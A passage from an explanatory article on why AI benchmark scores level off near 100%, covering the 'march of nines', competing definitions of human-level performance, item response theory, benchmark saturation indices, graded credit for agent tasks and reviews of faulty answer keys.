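Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

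Karpathy's rule is that each nine takes the same amount of work as the one before, so going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Both steps cut failures tenfold, but the first gains 9 points and the second only 0.9. By the same rule, halving the error from 10% to 5% takes as much work as halving it from 2% to 1%.

The power law is much less favourable. With α at 0.3, each nine requires about 2,000 times as much compute as the previous one. The two descriptions agree only if "work" means something like the number of times a developer multiplies the compute by a fixed factor, rather than the amount of compute.

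Karpathy based his rule on experience rather than measurement. He recalled that his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years, which would be 20 to 30 months per nine. He also linked the slow progress to the severe consequences of failure in driving, and failure is less serious in many other tasks.

Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from large models without extra effort, so building a new application might be more like taking a working car to another city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, and replied that language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone must fill.

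### Growing budgets and better methods

A step that requires ten times as much compute does not necessarily take ten times as long. If developers increase their compute tenfold every year, a power law with α at 0.3 halves the reducible error every year. Patel suggested in the interview that the current building programme would multiply the world's computing power by ten in a year or two. If the compute for a single training run grew at that rate, each halving would take one to two years, and each nine about three to seven. Progress would then match the march of nines in time, with each nine taking about as long as the last, but each would still require far more compute. This pace lasts only while compute keeps growing at that rate, which is a weakness of any forecast based on such a curve.

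Developers can also change the curve of accuracy against compute by using a better training method. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes a method that trains several branches from one shared starting point and combines them. At equal training compute, its fitted accuracy was 68.36%, against 66.52% for ordinary training, a gain of 1.84 points. Extending the curve for ordinary training to six times the compute gave 66.92%, a gain of only 0.40 points. These accuracies are far from the top of the scale, so the result does not show that similar gains are available at 95%.

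A single improvement of this kind may lower the whole curve without changing how steeply it falls, in which case each further halving of the error still requires the same multiple of compute. A steeper curve reduces that multiple. If a change of method raised α from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, the multiple would fall from ten to four. *Model Steering* (2025) reports that when an existing model was used to guide the training of a new one, the new model's ImageNet error fell faster with compute than it did with OpenCLIP, an established method.

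An apparent floor on the error rate can depend on the method. Zhai and colleagues' figures are consistent with a floor of about 13% when a model sees ten labelled pictures per class, but their largest model had an error rate of 9.55% after further training on ImageNet's full training set.

Another option is to use more compute on each answer. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of at least one correct program rises predictably with the number of attempts, and that extra attempts help more when a model has had more training. But extra attempts make a system more reliable only if something can pick out the correct one. Software tests can sometimes do that, but an ordinary exam question has no such check.

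The long-tail theories are also less discouraging if one general skill covers many rare cases. Michaud and colleagues give the example of sums such as 2534 + 7261. Almost all of them are rare, but a system that has learned to add does not need to see each one. Zhai and colleagues found that larger image models needed far fewer examples. One of their smallest models needed nearly 100 times as many images as a large one to reach the same ten-shot error rate. Feldman's theory applies to the cases that no general skill covers.

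How hard the last points are to gain therefore depends partly on whether the remaining failures share causes. Some do, since misread images accounted for most of the wrong answers that *Humanity's First Exam* categorized. Better image reading could remove many of those failures at once, even if each image is rare. A thousand unrelated failures would need closer to a thousand separate fixes.

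## The view that human level is not a fixed point

The last points before human level can be hard to gain only if human level has a fixed place on the scale. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that it usually doesn't, because the human score depends on the benchmark and on which people took it.

### Six candidates for the human line

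The broadest definition of human level is the performance of the average adult. Measuring it requires a sample of the general population. Human level can also mean the performance of a trained annotator, a non-expert who has learned the task from instructions and examples. *Human vs. Muppet* measured this baseline in 2019 for GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Its annotators averaged 87.1 after brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. A third definition is the performance of experts who work in the subject, like the PhDs who scored just under 70% on GPQA Diamond.

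The best individual is whoever in the sample scored highest. A panel's majority vote combines several people's answers, so one person's mistake is outvoted if most of the others avoid it. The last candidate is parity in a blind comparison, where a judge sees a system's work beside a professional's without knowing which is which. The two are at parity if the judge prefers each equally often.

Suppose a test has 200 questions about clauses in contracts, and a model answers 88% of them correctly.

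| Human reference | Human score | The model, at 88%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 62% | 26 points above |
| Trained annotator | 80% | 8 points above |
| Average contract lawyer | 88% | level |
| Best of 40 contract lawyers | 95% | 7 points below |
| Majority vote of five contract lawyers | 96% | 8 points below |

The same model could also lose a blind comparison if judges preferred a lawyer's written advice to the model's in two cases out of three.

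The last two rows of the table depend on further choices. If the five lawyers made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 98.6% of the time. The table assumes that they share some mistakes, since a confusing clause tends to confuse everyone. The best individual's score depends partly on luck. If 40 lawyers each had an 88% chance of answering any question correctly, the highest score among them would still be about 93%. Among 400 such lawyers, it would be about 94%.

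Where human level is set also affects how slow progress toward it looks. The model passes the average adult while still getting more than a third of the questions wrong. To match the panel, it must cut its error rate from 12% to 4%. If the error rate is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.3, that reduction requires about 39 times as much compute.

On many benchmarks, people also supplied the answer key, which builds a human limit into the scale. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth assumes people are better than any model trained on those labels. If the key is a panel's majority vote, the panel scores 100% by definition and no system can beat it.

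Other researchers treat the agreement between two annotators as the ceiling, though a system can exceed it, as in the emotion-label example above. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed in simulations that this is especially likely when the annotators are unreliable.

### What moves a human score

Testing conditions can change the result even when the group of people stays the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

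Kang and colleagues then tested people on 960 such questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two possible answers. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat the people who had unlimited time.

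For seven of the 20 models, the viewing conditions therefore determined whether the model beat people. Six others were ahead of people under all conditions, and seven were behind under all of them. Few would accept an 80-millisecond glimpse as a fair baseline. The two conditions without a time limit differed by only 5.2 points, and that difference came from showing the question before the picture as well as after it.

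The answer format had a larger effect. On four of the benchmarks, restoring the original answer options (up to five) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Some of that drop came from the lower chance of guessing right, and the models' scores fell by a similar amount.

Published baselines can be hard to reproduce. For V*, a test of small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but the participants in Kang and colleagues' study reached at most 60.6%. The comparison is rough because the study used only a sample of the questions and showed each picture at a fixed size, which may have made some details impossible to see.

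The human baseline also depends on who is recruited. According to Romero and colleagues, AI researchers often test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They cite a 2025 review in which Wei and colleagues found that human baselines often rested on small or convenient samples, that people and models sometimes answered different questions, and that many reports gave no measure of uncertainty.

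Pay can change how carefully people work. People who get a fixed fee per question earn more by rushing, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care. Calculators and search engines can also raise scores, so Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want people to have the same tools, instructions and response format as the AI system. Practice probably helps too. *Human vs. Muppet* calls its human score of 87.1 conservative, and its annotators had little training.

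Reporting these conditions would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should describe who took the test, how they recruited them, how they got people to perform at their best, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. With these details, a reader can at least tell which "human level" a model has passed.

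### A dispute from 2020 about low human scores

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the benchmark scores of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year. A researcher in natural language processing objected that human scores on such benchmarks are a poor endpoint.

The researcher's main example was SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Annotators answer its questions without a practical purpose to guide them, so they disagree on unusual examples because they interpret the text or the instructions differently. A low human score shows that the annotators were unreliable, and a model that matches it has not necessarily solved the task. In a real job, people are more reliable because they know the rules and what depends on their decision. The researcher suggested searching instead for questions on which people agree and the model is wrong.

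Finnveden accepted that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder. But he replied that people and machines are built so differently that each will be better at some things, and by the time machines are better at everything, they will be vastly better at most things. He cared more about when machines first surpass people at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but people working with computers could still do better than computers alone. A test that required computers to be better in every situation would have put the date they surpassed people at least 20 years too late.

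The two positions are compatible. The researcher's argument implies that matching one noisy human score is weak evidence, while Finnveden's endpoint requires results on many tasks. But "most things" still depends on which tasks are on the list, and if the human scores for those tasks are too low, a model will pass too many of them too early.

### A percentile among educated adults

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose both a list of abilities and a group of people. Their list has ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

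The system takes several tests of each faculty, and its developers should not have seen these tests in advance. Researchers give the same tests to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Burnell and colleagues set this minimum because many real tasks require knowledge people gain through education.

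Each faculty then gets a percentile, the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate.

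Most of the people used to define this human level would not reach it, because it requires being above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that requirement. Strengths in different faculties tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it must be less than half.

Percentiles also don't remove ceiling effects. If 40% of the sample gets full marks on a test, no system can outperform more than 60% of the sample. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks of varied difficulty, including some at the limits of human ability, which would help. They propose a plan for measurement, and the three profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They also leave open how to combine several tests into one score for a faculty.

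### Levels based on how many people succeed

Romero and colleagues replace the single human line with a scale, and their reference group is the whole world population, with or without schooling. If p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a base that sets the size of each step. With B at 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that a person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and so on. A system might then reach level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge, with no need for a verdict on whether it is "human-level" overall.

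To build the scale, a language model first rates how much each question demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. The human results come from existing tests, including PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, and ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests. No one has given these questions to a sample of the world's population, so a language model also estimates p. It receives the question, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate, then adjusts for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

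To check this step, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate among all test-takers. On ICAR, the estimates were wrong by three to four percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the models made the ordering of TIMSS questions less accurate.

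The check also covers only an easy version of the problem, because the subgroup and the full group took the same test. Extrapolating from 15-year-old students to everyone alive is a much bigger leap, and there is no true figure to compare the estimate with.

Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated success rates with the ratings and found that no single base fits every ability. Each additional level of "volume", the amount of material in the task, divided the share of people who succeed by about 32, while each level of knowledge divided it by about five. At level 3, one person in 33,000 would succeed for volume and one in 133 for knowledge, so the same level number would have meant very different levels of difficulty.

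For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly more difficult for people. For social cognition, questions with higher ratings were easier, probably because there were few examples at the higher levels. The method is only as good as these ratings and population estimates, and both are currently weak for some abilities.

### Comparing work side by side

A blind comparison avoids the problem of a human baseline near the maximum score. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a financial report. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by professionals and AI models.

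If a model's work is exactly as good as the professional's, each should win equally often. Without ties, parity is at 50%, so half of the scale lies above the human line. Ties move it. If a share t of comparisons between equals ends in a tie, the share that the model wins or ties is

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

If 20% of comparisons are ties, for example, parity is a win-or-tie rate of 60%. The best model that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, which is below parity regardless of how many were ties. When models get far enough ahead of professionals, evaluators can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's, but the scores then no longer compare models with people.

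This method also works where there is no right answer. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) had 43 professional video editors compare AI agents' edits with reference edits, in random order and without knowing who had made them. Three editors judged each of the 863 pairs and could answer only after both videos had played to the end. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their answers. They saw one line about the project's audience and purpose but not the full brief, so their answers reflect which video they preferred rather than how well each followed the client's instructions.

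The main drawback is the expert time required. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, and the main results use nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. Grading one model therefore takes about 2,000 hours, unless graders rank several models at once.

Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and such disagreement moves scores toward parity, a 50% win rate. If there are no ties and each judge independently picks the worse piece of work in a fraction ε of cases, two judges agree in (1 − ε)² + ε² of cases, which is 71% when ε is about 18%. At that error rate, a model whose work is better in 30% of comparisons would appear to win 37%, and one whose work is better in 80% would appear to win 69%.

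An AI judge is cheaper than human experts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Google's Gemini agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). The GDPval experts agreed with one another at a similar rate, but with only 32 comparisons, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to the high 80s.

Blinding can fail as well. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes included its own name, so some graders may have guessed which work came from a model.

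*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI work with a professional's, but its evaluators know which is which. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, each with the work a freelancer produced. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The standard is paid professional work, so evaluators must not penalise the AI for minor flaws that the freelancer's work shares. Knowing which version came from the AI could still bias them, particularly as their training covers common AI failures.

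The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Human level on this measure is below 100%, because a second freelancer of equal skill would presumably fail to match the first on some projects.

Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, much more often than the GDPval experts did. But the best AI agent passed on only 2.5% of projects, and two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them. However, the researchers also rechecked every pass, and they found no wrongly failed work in a sample of 50 projects.

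They expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved, and thought more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could counter this. Their evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, partly because many of the AI's errors were obvious. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on the index, so evaluators now face many more close decisions.

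## The view that the slowdown comes from the scoring scale

A benchmark's scores must flatten as they near 100%, even if the answer key is perfect and everyone agrees on what score counts as human level. The systems' ability could keep rising at a steady rate while their scores level off.

### From percentages to ability

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, every test-taker has an ability θ and every question has a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

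P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The table shows how that chance changes as ability rises from there in equal steps.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 |

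The first step adds 23 points and the fifth adds one, although ability grew by the same amount each time.

Inverting the formula gives ability as a function of the score. At a success rate of p, ability exceeds the question's difficulty by ln(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians call the logit. The logit is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes a slightly larger gain in ability (2.4) than going from 50% to 90% (2.2), though it adds 9 points instead of 40. If a system took a year to gain the first 40 points and 13 months to gain the next 9, its ability would have grown at a steady rate.

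Near 100% accuracy, each halving of the error rate covers about the same distance on the logit scale. Cutting errors from 10% to 5% is a gain of 0.75 units, and cutting them from 2% to 1% is a gain of 0.70. Karpathy's rule that every nine (going from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of work describes steady progress on this scale.

The power law for compute is also consistent with the scale. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in compute halved the error rate and so added about 0.7 units of ability. The two explanations can both be right about the same curve, because the scale measures how much ability a system gains and the power law describes the compute needed for that gain.

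A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which delays the flattening. Suppose half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4. As ability rises from 0 to 8 in steps of two, the score goes from 26% to 50%, 74%, 94% and 99%. Progress looks almost steady over the first three steps, then seems to stall in the last, which adds only 5 points.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

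A test on which every leading system scores 98% can hardly show whether ability is still rising. A harder test can, if some systems have taken both. Suppose model A scores 95% on an old test and 20% on a new one, while model B scores 99% and 60%. The models are 4 points apart on the old test and 40 points apart on the new one. In logits, the gaps are 1.7 and 1.8, so the two tests give nearly the same estimate of how much better B is. Each model's scores also imply that the new test is a little over four logits harder.

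Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A computer finds the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. It receives no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

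Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

On this scale, progress at the frontier has not flattened. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The top score rose from 136.6 that month to 162.5 in June 2026. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI notes that single benchmarks, by contrast, tend to saturate within one to three years.

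The same steady progress can look very different on two tests if their slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. By the same formula, going from 90% to 99% takes 11 points on ARC-AGI and 30 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is about ten months for ARC-AGI and just over two years for WeirdML.

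Steady progress on the index has still required rapidly growing amounts of training compute. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. At the average rate, one year of frontier progress would take about 26 times as much compute if methods stayed the same. Methods did improve. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

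The scale does not explain every plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 33.2% to 74.9% in the year to August 2025, a gain of 1.8 logits. It rose to 80.9% over the next six months, a gain of 0.35 logits, or 0.7 a year. The annual pace fell by 71% in percentage points and by 61% in logits, so the percentage scale accounts for only a small part of that slowdown. Scores of 75% to 81% are not high enough for the percentage scale to compress gains much.

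### What the straight line assumes

The argument assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that rises from 0% to 100% and then stops. It fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%. But the two differ sharply near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 99% takes a slightly larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 90% on the S-shaped curve, but less than a quarter as much on the straight line.

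This problem affects the overall rise in the index less than it affects any claim about the last few points of one test. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the two curves are similar. A leading model's position therefore depends largely on tests it has not yet mastered. Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks. In 95% of the fits, the frontier's yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included.

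Even a straight line on the index does not show that progress is steady by other measures. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about may not rise in proportion. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. Researchers can say with some confidence that ability is still rising, but how fast it is rising depends on the unit they choose.

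A single number may also not be enough to describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This matters at the top of a benchmark if the last questions need a different skill from the rest. For instance, if most of a model's remaining failures come from misreading images, its general ability can rise for a year without raising its score. That plateau would reflect a real weakness that an index of general ability does not show.

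The choice of benchmarks adds to the difficulty. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, which developers have worked hard to improve. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 on several measures, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Faulty answer keys distort the ability scale more than they distort the percentage. On the test from the earlier example, with 6% faulty keys that a system never matches, true accuracies of 95% and 99% appear as 89.3% and 93.1%, which shrinks the gap between them from 1.65 logits to 0.48. Under the formula, a perfect system's score of 94% would correspond to an ability only 2.75 units above the test's difficulty. Anyone who converts scores to logits without allowing for the noise ceiling will see ability level off when it has not.

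### How tightly the top scores are packed

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 language benchmarks, measures the crowding that a flattening scale produces. It starts from the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best's, divided by the standard error of that gap. If R is the result, the index is

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation measure S is 1 when the top five models have equal scores, 0.37 when the gap between them is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 29 benchmarks, 14 had very high saturation.

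The standard error in this formula is larger than the usual one because it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few very large datasets from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Ordinary statistics would clearly separate them. The index treats the test as if it had 100 questions and gives a score of 0.41, which counts as moderate saturation.

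When Akhtar and colleagues changed this convention, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but about four in five moved to another of the five saturation categories, mostly to a neighbouring one. So the order is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

The researchers then used a regression to test many properties together as predictors of saturation. A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones were less so. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, which gives a larger test a smaller standard error. The effect of age is modest, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance alone could explain.

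Several features thought to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 were private. Tests that required written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests, and using questions built from templates was not associated with more saturation. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of a similar age.

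Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any test that stays fixed. Their result on test age is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with a steady rise in ability, which would also bring more models to the top of an old test. Neither the index nor the regression distinguishes between these explanations.

### Runs that pass by different margins

Top scores can also bunch together because most benchmarks for AI agents record only whether a run passed. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs on eight such benchmarks to see how much information pass/fail scoring discards. They sorted systems into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever a system was significantly worse than the leader of the current one.

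Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that give better solutions higher scores. The top ten models form three tiers by average contest score. Dong and colleagues then graded the same runs pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten formed a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass-or-fail grades didn't show by how much.

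The top ten still formed one tier when runs below the median human received partial credit, but all three tiers returned when runs received credit for their margin above the median human. With only 40 contests, the third tier is uncertain, but at least two tiers appeared in 99.6% of random resamples of the tasks.

A different problem appears on SWE-bench Verified, where the top agents solve different tasks but get nearly the same total scores. On September 1, 2026, the top ten agents on its official leaderboard were within 3.6 points of one another, and no pair differed significantly. In September 2024, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. The 2026 agents still had room to improve, since the best of them solved about 80% of the tasks and the ten together solved 91%.

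The figure of 91% is probably too high. Ten agents have ten chances to pass weak tests with a wrong fix, and a stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes. The stricter tests identified a leading group, reducing the top tier among the best 30 agents from 23 agents to five. But they did not settle the order of agents with adjacent ranks, because correcting the results reversed 8 of 18 adjacent pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random.

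### Why a higher bar only moves the problem

The usual response to a saturated benchmark is a harder one. In item response theory, when every task has a single pass mark, raising the mark helps separate strong models but makes weak ones harder to tell apart. For example, four models with abilities of 0, 1, 4 and 5 units above the mark pass 50%, 73%, 98% and 99% of the time, so the mark separates only the weaker pair. If the mark rises by four units, the stronger pair pass 50% and 73% of the time, but the weaker pair pass only 2% and 5%.

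Dong and colleagues found the same thing on ALE-Bench, where they could apply any pass mark to every run. They split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. When they raised the mark from the median human to the contest winner, the top ten later models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. A mark tuned to separate the earlier models left the later top ten tied. Setting a different mark for each contest, at the level that half the earlier models reached, did not help either. A real new version of the benchmark would also add tasks, which this experiment did not do.

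Six pass marks per contest did separate the later models, into three tiers. Graded credit takes this idea to its limit by giving credit at every level of performance. For a quantity J that should be as large as possible, such as how many times faster a program runs, Dong and colleagues propose

s = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

where J_base is a baseline and J_ref is the result of a human or expert. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3. A run that fails the basic check for validity gets 0 however fast it is.

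Suppose an expert made a program run twice as fast, and the baseline is no speed-up. An agent that also doubles the speed scores 1, which is human level. The scale continues past that level, so an agent that makes the program four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3. An agent that makes it only 1.4 times as fast scores about a half. A pass mark at the expert's level would give the first three agents the same score.

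The logarithm makes credit add up when improvements multiply, so doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. It also stops a few tasks from dominating the total. Scores on one ALE-Bench contest span a factor of about 10,000, and if credit were proportional to the contest score, 5% of the tasks would supply 79% of the total. With the logarithm, they supply 11%. The limit of 3 serves the same purpose and affected only 4% of runs. On ALE-Bench, this score put the earlier top ten in two tiers and the later top ten in three.

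### Tasks with nothing above "correct"

Graded credit helped distinguish the leaders only where pass-or-fail scoring no longer did. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring already divided the top ten into four tiers, while graded credit divided them into three. On the time-horizon tasks from the research group METR, only 3.7% of runs beat the human reference, so there was little performance above that level for graded credit to measure.

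Many tasks have no margin. Dong and colleagues examined how tests determine success in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In 18 of its 89 tasks, the test measures a quantity and compares it with a threshold. In one of these, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and the test times the new query, checks the time against the limit and then discards it. The other 71 tasks have no such quantity. Neither did any task in samples of 20 to 30 from SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, although samples that small could miss such tasks even if they made up as much as 10% or 15% of a benchmark.

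Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the 18 tasks with four models and recorded the quantities that the thresholds had reduced to pass or fail. Three of the models tied on pass-or-fail scoring. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all of those three models' runs passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast. Across the 13 tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution. The differences on single tasks were large, but with three attempts per task they did not produce a firm overall ranking. Graded credit separated only one of the three tied pairs, and only when the comparison included failed runs.

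Professional work such as the GDPval tasks is also hard to score, because no single quantity measures how good a financial report is compared with a colleague's. On an exam question or a bug fix with one right outcome, a system cannot do better than correct, but benchmark builders can still separate the leading systems with stricter checks, more attempts per task or many more tasks.

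## How many of the remaining failures are the test's fault

Researchers can check whether a test is responsible for a system's remaining failures by reviewing items the system got wrong and deciding whether the system or the item is at fault. Teams that have done this since 2022 have attributed between about a quarter and well over half of the failures to the test. The results vary partly because the teams chose the items to review in different ways.

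### Every mistake of one model

By 2022, the best image models scored above 96% on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels for a picture with several objects. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one such model, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 pictures. In 221 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had yet judged whether it was right.

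A panel of five reviewers compared the pictures with others of the same class and searched the web when they were unsure. In one case, the model answered "taxi cab" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design, so they accepted the answer.

The panel decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the model was right, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel rated 155 of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, the model had called some pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

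The 378 mistakes had little in common. Most confusions between two classes occurred only once or twice, and the most frequent, such as American chameleon with green lizard, occurred five times each. This fits the long-tail explanation, and Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that adding data for a few classes would fix few of the mistakes.

After correcting the labels for one model, the panel still found labeling problems when it reviewed a second, Greedy Soups. Of that model's apparent mistakes, 198 involved answers the panel had not yet judged, and in 92 of these the model was right or the label was problematic.

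A review limited to failures can only raise a model's score. If a label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, the answer is marked correct and nobody reviews the picture, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison with people may also have been biased in the models' favour, because the panel reviewed the models' mistakes but not those of the best human labeller. On 1,000 of the pictures, with the corrected labels, ViT-3B scored 97.8% and Greedy Soups 98.6%, against 97.4% for that labeller.

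The 298 cases are 44% of the model's apparent mistakes but only 1.5% of the 20,000 pictures. Mistaking 44% for the share of faulty pictures in the whole test would overstate the known faults about thirtyfold.

### A random sample of the whole test

Estimating how many questions in a whole test are faulty requires a sample chosen without regard to which ones models got wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) used such a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, tracing them to their original source where they could. The 5,700 labelled questions make up a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

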